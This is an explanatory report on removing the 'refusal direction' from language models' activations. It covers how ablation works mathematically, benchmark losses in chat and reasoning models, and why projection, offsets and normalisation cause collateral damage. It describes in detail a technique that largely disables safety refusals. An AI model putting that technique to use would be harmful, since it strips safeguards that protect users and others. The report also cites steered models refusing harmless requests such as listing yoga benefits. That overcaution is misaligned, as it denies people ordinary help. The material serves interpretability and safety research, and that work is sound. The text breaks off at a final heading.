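# Why removing a refusal direction can damage a language model's other abilities, and how the overlap is measured

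## Activations, the refusal direction and its removal

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To turn such a model into a chat assistant, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests that could cause harm. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in a wide range of these assistants depends on a single direction in the space of numbers that the model computes internally. When they deleted that direction as the model ran, the model mostly stopped refusing. Such experiments test what a part of a system does, much as biologists disable a gene to see what changes, but the deletion can affect more than one ability. Deleting the refusal direction has left the other abilities of some models almost intact and has damaged those of others. Much of the proposed explanation is geometric and concerns how far the refusal direction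 overlaps with the directions that carry arithmetic, factual knowledge and other abilities.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and mathematically it is a vector. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, but real activations have from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

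The language models discussed here are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Each layer of a transformer takes its input from a running vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. At any point it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so much later layers can use a result from an early one. Altering the stream at one point therefore alters the input of every layer after it.

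### Concepts as directions

In this report, a direction is a vector of length 1. An activation's component along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The component is large when the activation points strongly in that direction, zero when the two are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when the activation points the opposite way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness. A large component along it means that the model, at that layer, represents its input as very furry. A few directions together span a subspace, the set of all vectors that combining them can produce. For instance, two independent directions span a plane.

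The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models represent features of the input, such as furriness, as directions. Its best-known illustration uses vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises this to whole activations, describing an activation as a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation has to be a weighted sum of their directions.

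Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis contains two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that the model stores features by adding up directions, and the second is that a dot product is enough to recover a feature's value. The second does not follow from the first, and even where both hold, the direction that recovers a feature need not be the direction that stores it. In their example, the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" point partly the same way, but each value can be recovered perfectly because the vector that recovers each feature is orthogonal to the one that stores the other.

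The linear representation hypothesis is perhaps too loose to be judged as a single claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation. There is also reason to doubt it, because sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a few features from a long list, produce different lists when only their random starting point changes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that real features could still exist, with small autoencoders finding the most common ones and larger autoencoders adding rarer ones. If so, the features a small autoencoder finds should also appear in larger ones. About 70% of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match at every larger size, up to 131,072. This is decent support,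 but it doesn't account for the other 30%, and it comes from two models that turn texts into vectors for comparison, not from chat assistants.

Researchers often estimate a concept's direction with a difference of means. They run the model on two groups of inputs that differ in the concept, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other. Averaging tends to cancel random variation within each group, so the subtraction leaves what separates the two groups. They then divide the result by its length to get a direction.

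An alternative is to train a classifier to tell the groups apart and use the direction it learns. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this can fail to find the right direction. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another, not quite orthogonal to it. The classifier's direction will tilt away from the unrelated feature because that improves accuracy, so it will separate true from false well but no longer match the direction of truth. They compared the two methods by adding each estimated direction to a model's activations and measuring how much this changed the model's labeling of false statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), directions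 from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 by difference of means and 0.33 by logistic regression, a standard classifier, although both methods sorted true from false about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61. A reproduction of the 13-billion-parameter difference-of-means result with the software toolkit *MURANO* (2026) gave 0.88.

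*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), building on work by Nora Belrose, also gives a theoretical argument for using the difference of means. It assumes that a model encodes a concept linearly but that nobody knows exactly how. Under this assumption, the difference of means is the only direction certain to push the concept the right way for every admissible encoding.

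Even so, the method cannot separate the difference the experimenter had in mind from other differences between the groups. Marks and Tegmark ran into this problem in the 13-billion-parameter model. Statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one number is smaller than another separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a "truth direction" from the first set would have pointed the wrong way for the second. (In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared a direction.) Harmful and harmless requests likewise differ in subject, vocabulary and how dangerous the subject is, as well as in whether a model refuses them.

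### Removing a direction

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along a direction to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to that direction as it was. Researchers also call this projecting the direction out. With x for the activation and r for a direction of length 1, the new activation is

x' = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x is a number, the component of x along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r, and the subtraction removes that part.

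For example, the vector r = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the activation is x = (2, 1), its component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of x along r is 2r = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this part leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The effect of ablation on an activation depends on the activation's direction. The vector (4, −3) is orthogonal to r, so it doesn't change. The vector (3, 4) lies wholly along r and becomes (0, 0). The vector (5, 5), whose component along r is 7, becomes (0.8, −0.6), the same result as for (2, 1), and no later layer can recover the difference between the two. In this two-dimensional example, ablation removes half of the dimensions. In a model whose activations have several thousand dimensions, removing one seems minor, so serious damage from a single ablation needs an explanation.

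Steering, by contrast, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to change behaviour: x' = x + cr, where c sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, derived a vector from the word "weddings" and added it inside GPT-2 XL, an older model. When they added it at the most effective layer, more than 90% of outputs mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% before. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of its component along r. Subtracting 2r takes (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), just as ablation did, but it also takes (4, −3), which has no component along r, to (2.8, −4.6). The distance between (2, 1) and (5, 5) doesn't change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise describes steering as changing the constant that a layer adds to its output.

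Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality and found that its reliability varied widely. Steering worked better when the two groups of training examples were well separated along the steering direction. Braun suggests that some behaviours do not correspond closely enough to any single direction, which is another reason to treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation.

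Fine-tuning retrains a model on new examples, adjusting its parameters to improve its answers. Nobody specifies in advance which directions the adjustment will affect, and Turner and colleagues note that fine-tuning has known side effects on overall performance. Ablation involves no learning. The experimenter knows exactly which component was removed, so if an ability declines afterwards, the removal caused the decline. This gives ablation a considerable advantage for studying collateral damage, meaning changes in behaviour that an intervention was not supposed to cause.

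### The finding of 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to 13 chat models with openly available weights. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). For each model, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they mostly complied after the refusal direction was ablated.

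Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one Gemma model replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". In a forum preview of the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same model declines to list five books on machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical.

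Ablation alone can't rule out that the direction carries some general resource that refusals happen to need. Adding the direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests, which shows that more of it is enough to cause a refusal. The working definition of a refusal direction is therefore a direction whose removal reduces refusals and whose addition causes them.

That definition covers only what the direction does. Arditi and colleagues write that its meaning remains unclear, that it could represent "harm" or "danger", and that it may not correspond to any concept people have a word for. If it represents danger in general, a model might well use it when answering an innocent question about medicines or fire safety, and ablation would then disturb those answers too. Arditi and colleagues also regard the paper as proof that such a direction exists rather than as a study of how best to find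 it, and they warn that the result may not extend to larger or later models.

Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) reviews, has found families of directions that can control refusal, but the simple estimate is still in use. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, computes a difference-of-means refusal direction in six newer open models. It leaves requests about suicide and self-harm out of the calculation to test whether a direction from ordinary harmful requests predicts refusals on those topics.

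### What removal ought to cost

If refusal were separate from a model's other abilities, none of them would depend on the component of an activation along r, and setting that component to zero would not affect arithmetic or general knowledge. Arditi and colleagues came fairly close to this result on most of their tests, with the consistent exception of a test of truthfulness. Researchers can measure whether the result holds more widely by giving a model the same tests before and after the ablation.

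Five such examinations, or benchmarks, recur in this literature:

- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some at school level and some at professional level.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
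- TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that invite a common misconception as the answer.
- AIME is an American competition for strong school mathematicians. The Mathematical Association of America describes it as 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA asks graduate-level science questions.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* counts GPQA as saturated, meaning the best models have little left to gain on it. Saturation matters less for measuring damage than for measuring progress, because a model near the top of the scale can still lose many points. Faulty questions are a bigger problem. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 2% of the questions in the mathematics part of MMLU and 42% of those in GSM8K were invalid, so a change of about one point on GSM8K is weak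 evidence of a change in ability. A single AIME paper has so few questions that each one is worth nearly seven percentage points.

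## How much ability is lost when the refusal direction is removed

In the chat models of 2024, ablating the refusal direction cost little on most tests. Arditi and colleagues examined each of their 13 models before and after the ablation, using MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and several other tests, among them ARC, a set of school science questions. These are the scores for the largest model in each family, with the score before ablation to the left of the arrow:

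| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

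On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, seven of the fifteen scores rose and eight fell, which is about what chance would produce. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and in all eight smaller models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B. If ablation had no effect on TruthfulQA and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries. Models from the same family resemble each other, so this figure somewhat overstates the certainty, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

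On the other tests, 11 of the 13 models stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of their original scores, so chance could plausibly explain their changes. The exceptions were Yi 34B and Qwen 7B. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a relative loss of 13%. Qwen 1.8B lost only 0.3 points on GSM8K and Qwen 14B lost 1.0, so neither model family nor size accounts for Qwen 7B's drop.

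Arditi and colleagues ran these tests without the formatting that normally marks a user's message, following the practice of a public leaderboard. They had estimated the refusal direction from formatted conversations, so the tests measured the models in a somewhat different setting from the one in which they refuse. The measured losses might therefore be smaller or larger than those in actual use.

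Later studies of chat models found similar results. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before and after removing the refusal direction. GSM8K scores rose from 83.8 to 84.7 for Qwen and from 76.9 to 77.0 for Llama. On harder mathematics problems, Qwen stayed at 38.6 and Llama rose from 14.4 to 15.8. GPQA scores fell by about one point for both. TruthfulQA scores fell again, from 62.9 to 60.2 for Qwen and from 55.0 to 50.8 for Llama.

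*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) also ablated a random direction, to check whether removing any single direction would do as much harm as removing the refusal direction. On 1,000 MMLU questions, removing the refusal direction changed the scores of five of the six models tested by at most 0.7 points. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7 to 72.6 without the refusal direction, but scored 74.8 without the random one. Even with the control, this 2.1-point fall is only weak evidence of damage, because a score near 75 on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

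However, the loss on mathematics varies widely between models and removal methods. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) describes the GSM8K math benchmark as particularly sensitive, because a small disturbance partway through a calculation can make the answer wrong.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often a long one, before it answers. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal directions in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the outputs of its much larger R1.

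They again used a difference of means, but compared requests the models refused with requests the models answered, instead of comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. For each model they estimated the direction twice, once from activations averaged over the tokens at the end of the prompt and once from activations averaged over the chain of thought. The two estimates generally had a low cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed in quite different directions.

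Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the damage by ablating the chain-of-thought estimate in four models and testing them on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The ablated model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the falls were typically between 5% and 30% in relative terms. A relative fall of 30% takes a score of 50 down to 35.

The tests are small, so the size of any one drop in score is uncertain. The published error bars extend one standard error in each direction. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of questions. That is about 9 points for 30 questions (two AIME papers), about 3.5 points for 200 questions (roughly the size of GPQA Diamond), and 0.4 points for 14,000 questions (roughly the size of MMLU).

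The difference between the two scores is even more uncertain than either score. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference on 30 questions would be about 13 points, so even a fall from 50 to 35 would not be clear evidence on its own. But both versions of the model answer the same questions, which reduces the uncertainty because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. However, reasoning models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on a second run.

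The consistency of the drops is better evidence of lost ability than their size. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of the 12 would fall about 2% of the time. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because the three tests of each model are not independent. It seems fairly safe to conclude that these models lost some ability, but not that any one model lost a specific amount of mathematical ability.

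Yamaguchi and colleagues also counted outputs that hit a fixed length limit before finishing. Some chains of thought did so because the model got stuck in a loop or produced gibberish. In GPT-OSS-20B, 2.4% of outputs were unfinished before ablation. Ablating the end-of-prompt estimate raised this to 39.9%, while ablating the chain-of-thought estimate raised it only to 4.1%. In the other three models, the rate stayed below 3% with either estimate.

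The 39.9% does not explain the benchmark losses. The benchmarks used the chain-of-thought estimate, and the counts of unfinished outputs come from 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, not from benchmark questions. The counts do show that two directions with similar effects on refusal can do very different amounts of damage. On a larger set of requests, both estimates reduced GPT-OSS-20B's refusals from 93% to 7% or less, but only one often left the model unable to finish.

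Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general abilities in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. They may be right, but their experiment differs from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 experiment in more than the type of model. The tests are harder and the answers much longer. The two studies also chose their directions differently. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction that changed the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead required that most outputs stay coherent and complete, which could let through a more damaging direction.

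Qwen3-8B allows a partial comparison because the MMLU study with the random-direction control also tested it. There it had to answer within four tokens, too few for a chain of thought, and its score rose from 69.4 to 70.1 after the ablation. On the reasoning tests, only two scores across all the models didn't fall, so at least one of Qwen3-8B's three scores did. The two studies ablated different directions, however, so the comparison can't establish whether the chain of thought explains the difference. A cleaner experiment would ablate one direction in one model and give it the same questions with and without a chain of thought.

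### Why a small change in output probabilities can hide a loss

To prevent collateral damage, Arditi and colleagues (2024) limited how much removing a refusal direction could change the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. They ran each model on 32 harmless prompts with and without the direction removed, and accepted the direction only if the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence was below 0.1. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

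All 13 directions passed the divergence test, but their divergences did not show which model would lose the most arithmetic ability. Qwen 7B had a divergence of 0.069 and lost 6.3 points on GSM8K when its direction was removed. Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B had higher divergences, 0.091 and 0.092, but lost only 0.7 and 0.3 points.

The average divergence can be small even if the model's output changes a lot on a few prompts. If the divergence were 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other 31, the average would be 0.094, which is under the limit. An ability that few of the harmless prompts require, such as multi-step arithmetic, could therefore get much worse without raising the average much.

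The researchers compared the probabilities at the end of the prompt, which cover only the first token of the reply. This can miss a loss of ability, because a reply to a word problem can begin with the same word whether or not the calculation that follows is correct.

Small changes also add up over a long answer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will solve the problem about 90% of the time. At 99.7% per step, it will succeed only about 74% of the time. The drop of 0.2 percentage points per step would be very hard to see in the output probabilities, but it lowers the test score by about 16 points. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but the accumulation of errors is still one reason to expect larger losses on long chains of thought than on multiple-choice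 questions.

The measure can also overstate the loss of ability. For example, a model that now writes "begin" where it used to write "start" has changed its output probabilities without losing any ability.

Measuring the change over whole replies works better. Arditi and colleagues had each unmodified model write replies to 100 harmless instructions, then checked how well the ablated version predicted them. They used cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise per token, so a higher loss means that the ablated model would have written something more different. The four largest increases were in these models:

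- Yi 34B, from 0.191 to 0.259
- Gemma 2B, from 0.254 to 0.311
- Qwen 7B, from 0.242 to 0.278
- Yi 6B, from 0.277 to 0.311

Only Yi 34B and Qwen 7B had significantly lower scores on the ordinary benchmarks, while Yi 6B and Gemma 2B fell the most on TruthfulQA. The changes on ordinary web text were much smaller, and prediction loss decreased slightly in several models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a rule, and I picked out this pattern after seeing the results.

 

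### Lost knowledge or a changed disposition

The drop in TruthfulQA scores has at least two possible explanations. The ablated model may have lost some of the knowledge needed to distinguish the truth from a common misconception. Or it may have kept that knowledge but become more likely to give answers that agree with a falsehood. The second would be a change in disposition, meaning a change in which answers the model tends to give rather than which it can give.

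Arditi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They note that TruthfulQA includes categories close to the subjects that models refuse, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Their example question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama 3 8B rejects the premise and replies that there is no conclusive evidence for it. The ablated version also replies that there is no definitive proof, but then offers reasons why a government might hide the truth, such as national security and fear of panic. Its answer still contains the relevant fact but doesn't use it to correct the question. Ablation doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers asked an ablated Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and explained why the Earth is round.

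The other benchmarks fit this explanation too. MMLU and ARC scores barely change, but they should fall along with TruthfulQA scores if ablation erased facts in general. This evidence is not conclusive, because the tests cover different facts, and knowledge of popular misconceptions could be easier to damage than knowledge of school chemistry.

Kabir and Tiganj's results weaken the case for a single, general readiness to go along with the user. They asked their models about things that don't exist and counted how often the models accepted them as real. After ablation, the rate rose from 61% to 76% in the Qwen model but fell from 16% to 13% in the Llama model. The Llama model nevertheless had the larger fall on TruthfulQA, so whatever lowered that score did not make it more likely to accept invented things as real.

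The Qwen model's score on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements, also fell from 83.4 to 68.4, while the Llama model's fell only from 84.9 to 83.0. Kabir and Tiganj asked the ablated models whether harmful requests broke safety policies. The Llama model's judgments were almost as strict as before, while the Qwen model's had become more lenient. So the ablated Llama model still largely recognises harm but complies anyway. The ablated Qwen model either recognises harm less well or reports it less readily, and we can't tell which from the scores.

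The clearest evidence that ablation can change a model's disposition comes from a task that none of the tested models ever refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models play the research director of an investment fund. Each model read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall. Fafuła tested the original and ablated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-30B on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. Each version made five predictions per company per week, for a total of 21,600 across the four versions.

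The ablated models predicted more often that a stock would rise, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Both models also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, while Qwen's rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models still largely followed instructions. Every answer had the required format, but Gemma named a specific price or event that would change its decision in only 85% of answers, down from 95%.

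None of the versions showed any skill at predicting share prices for the ablation to damage. But the Warsaw market's main index rose by 15.4% over the period, which made optimistic predictions look skilled. On the largest companies, the ablated Gemma model did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse in weeks when it fell. A test given only in rising weeks would have recorded an improvement in ability, even though only the model's optimism had changed. TruthfulQA could wrongly show a loss of ability, because its questions invite false answers and a more agreeable model will score lower even if it has lost no knowledge.

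Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, but the findings on wording and confidence were exploratory. The study also shows that a technical fault can easily be mistaken for collateral damage. Fafuła used ablated models published by someone else, and one had an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded those results and reran the test. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed by different methods, and its main finding did not hold up in a clean comparison.

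Researchers could distinguish lost knowledge from changed disposition by examining the model's activations as well as its answers. They would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones, much as Marks and Tegmark did. They would test it on the facts behind the TruthfulQA questions before and after the ablation. If the probe still told true from false while the model's answers got worse, the information would still be present in the activations, and changed disposition would be the more likely cause. If both got worse, lost knowledge would be more plausible.

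But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the later layers may no longer be able to use it. Asking about the same facts neutrally would also help. If a model answers a question about a UFO cover-up as if the cover-up were real, but correctly answers a plain question about whether UFOs are known to be alien ships, it still has the fact and can state it.

Some studies train a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and count refusals as wrong answers. If the model refuses often, the probe might mostly detect refusals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer 62.9% of the questions in one factual test, compared with 1.7% for a Qwen model. When the researchers left the refusals out, the probe could still tell right answers from wrong ones in Llama, and a separate signal showed whether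 the model would decline. The results for Qwen3 did not separate in this way. Ablating the refusal direction could disable a probe that had learned to detect refusals, which would look like lost knowledge even if the model still had every fact.

For now, a changed disposition seems a better explanation than lost knowledge for most of the fall on TruthfulQA. Scores on general knowledge hardly change, and the ablated model in the UFO example still states the fact that it fails to act on. But one example is weak evidence, and the benchmark scores alone can't rule out some loss of knowledge.

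### The cost of strengthening refusal

Strengthening refusal can also damage a model's other abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with refusal in two small models, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and held those features at a high value while the models ran. Higher values made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more unsafe requests, but also refuse more safe ones and score lower on benchmarks.

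Some of that loss could come from refusals, because a model that refuses a harmless test question gets no marks for it even if it knows the answer. Some could also come from the autoencoder, which reproduces activations imperfectly even without steering, so the study also tested a model with the autoencoder in place and no features changed.

Subtracting the refusal direction reduces refusals much as ablation does, but it also damages the model's other abilities. In Llama 3 8B, Arditi and colleagues found that ablation raised the loss on the model's own replies from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. Activations on harmless prompts already have little of the refusal component, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes them well outside their normal range.

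The loss of ability also depends on which feature the researchers choose. In the autoencoder study, two features of Llama 3.1 8B could produce the same improvement in refusing unsafe requests, but benchmark scores were higher with one than with the other.

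## How projection removes part of an unrelated ability

Removing the refusal direction can harm an ability that has nothing to do with refusal if a later part of the model takes information from the same direction. The size of the loss follows from the definition of ablation. Suppose that a later component takes information from the activation x along a direction w, called its readout. It computes the dot product w·x. Ablation replaces x with x − r(r·x), so the reading becomes

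w·x' = w·x − (w·r)(r·x)

The reading therefore changes by −(w·r)(r·x), where w·r is the cosine of the angle between w and r if both have length 1. The change is zero if the readout is orthogonal to r or if the task's activations have no component along r.

For example, the refusal direction r = (1, 0, 0) and the readout direction w = (0.2, 0.98, 0) are about 78° apart. The activation x = (0.1, 1, 0) has a small refusal component, and ablation lowers the readout w · x from 1.00 to 0.98. For x = (5, 1, 0), the readout falls from 1.98 to 0.98, a loss of about half. Both directions are the same in the two cases, so the angle between them doesn't determine the size of the loss alone. In Llama 3 8B, activations on harmless prompts have little of the refusal component, which helps explain why ablation did so little harm there.

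Ablation removes an activation's whole component along r, and a difference of means doesn't show how large that component is. Suppose harmful prompts average 5 along r and harmless ones average 2, or the averages are 3 and 0. The gap is the same, but ablation takes 2 from a typical harmless activation in the first case and nothing in the second. Khemais (2026) proves a more general result in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* by comparing ablation with patching, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input. Ablation shifts a linear readout in proportion to the component's level, while patching shifts it in proportion to the difference between the two inputs, and the size of one shift doesn't limit the size of the other. In a small transformer trained on a lookup task, patching one component flipped the answer 85% of the time, but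 ablating the weights that feed it still left 57% of answers correct.

Projecting out a refusal direction r removes more than the model's refusal signal. Khemais points out that this differs from deleting the refusal term from a sum of directions, because projection also removes whatever the other terms have along r. Suppose an activation is ar + bv, where r = (1, 0, 0), a is the strength of refusal, and b is a number the model needs for arithmetic, stored along v = (0.2, 0.98, 0). Deleting the refusal term would leave bv intact. Projection leaves (0, 0.98b, 0), so a component that reads along v gets about 0.96b instead of b, even on a prompt where a is zero. In general, if the model stores and reads a value along a direction whose cosine with r is c, projection removes a fraction c² of it.

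A component that reads along (0, 1, 0) gets the same value before and after the ablation, even though the direction that stores the arithmetic value overlaps r. Garg and colleagues draw the same distinction between the direction that stores a feature and the direction that recovers it. An experimenter who measures only the angle between stored features may therefore predict a loss that does not occur.

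### A constant offset and varying information

Ablation can remove a constant from every reading or remove a difference between inputs, and these do different kinds of harm. Let m be the average of r·x over the inputs of some task. The change in the reading then splits into two parts:

−(w·r)m − (w·r)(r·x − m)

The first part is the same for every input. The second varies from input to input, so it can carry information.

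With r and w as before, the activations (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0) give readings of 1.98 and 1.00 before ablation, and 0.98 and 0 after it. The readings still differ by 0.98, so they still distinguish the two activations, but a later component that responds only to readings above 1.5 will no longer respond to the first. The activations (5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give readings of 1.98 and 0.98 before ablation, but both give 0.98 after it, so no change of threshold can separate them.

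Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that setting a component to zero often doesn't give it the value it normally has when a behaviour is absent, because typical activations lie far from the zero vector. They tested adding the average component back after removing it. In one model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced nonsense, but adding the average back produced coherent text. The average is the same for every input, so it can't carry information about any particular one. That model's collapse therefore seems to have come mainly from losing this constant offset.

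Other kinds of ablation raise the same issue. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model and describes a popular alternative, mean ablation, which sets a component to its average over some reference inputs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation on the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement. In five of seven models, the losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. Average activations in those models were close to zero, so both methods did nearly the same thing. In GPT-2, whose averages were often clearly different from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

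That study ablated single units, but the same comparison would work for a refusal direction. If a benchmark score falls under plain ablation and recovers when the experimenter restores the average, most of the loss came from removing that constant offset. However, an average over everyday requests may be wrong for mathematics problems, and restoring it would then leave part of the offset missing.

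### Normalisation

Transformers rescale an activation before later components use it, and the loss formula doesn't account for this. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared coordinates) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Apart from the gains, this gives every activation the same length and keeps its direction.

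Ablating r shortens the activation, so RMSNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. If a share s of the activation's squared length lies along r, the remaining components grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). This factor is a negligible 1.005 when s is 1%, but 1.41 when s is 50%. Orthogonality to r therefore protects a readout only when the refusal component is a small part of the activation. In the example of x = (5, 1, 0), s is 96% and the factor is 5.1. The normalised reading along (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to r, rises from 0.34 to 1.73. The normalised reading along w rises from 0.67 to 1.70, even though the raw reading falls by half.

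*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this enlargement in the small model Pythia-160M after ablation of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. On the tokens where the head mattered most, normalisation scaled up the remaining signal in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on what replaced the head's output. In that experiment, the enlargement partly repaired the damage because it could strengthen other components that favoured the same answer.

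Whether rescaling an activation does harm depends on what the model uses its length for. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), classifiers given only the length of an activation did little better than chance at recognising four sets of concepts, so rescaling should leave most of that information intact. But at high steering strengths, a method that kept the length exactly the same still caused substantial losses of ability.

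Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found that matching verbs to subjects did depend on the length of activations. They moved activations in Pythia-410M a fixed distance by changing either their direction or their length. At a distance of 5, roughly 20–30% of a typical activation's length, changing the direction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.76, while changing the length raised it by 0.70. But accuracy at matching verbs to subjects fell by 1.6 points after changes in direction and by 20.4 after changes in length. Ablation usually changes both, so a test of general prediction could miss harm to grammar. However, Pythia uses an older normalisation, and the pattern was different in models with RMSNorm.

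*Chaos in reason* (2026) derives how RMSNorm changes a small error. Normalisation deletes the part of the error that points along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's root mean square. The rest therefore grows if the root mean square is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1. Khemais shows that an error can grow by a factor of at most the largest gain divided by roughly the root mean square, so a coordinate with a high gain can turn a small loss into a large one.

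### Removal at every layer

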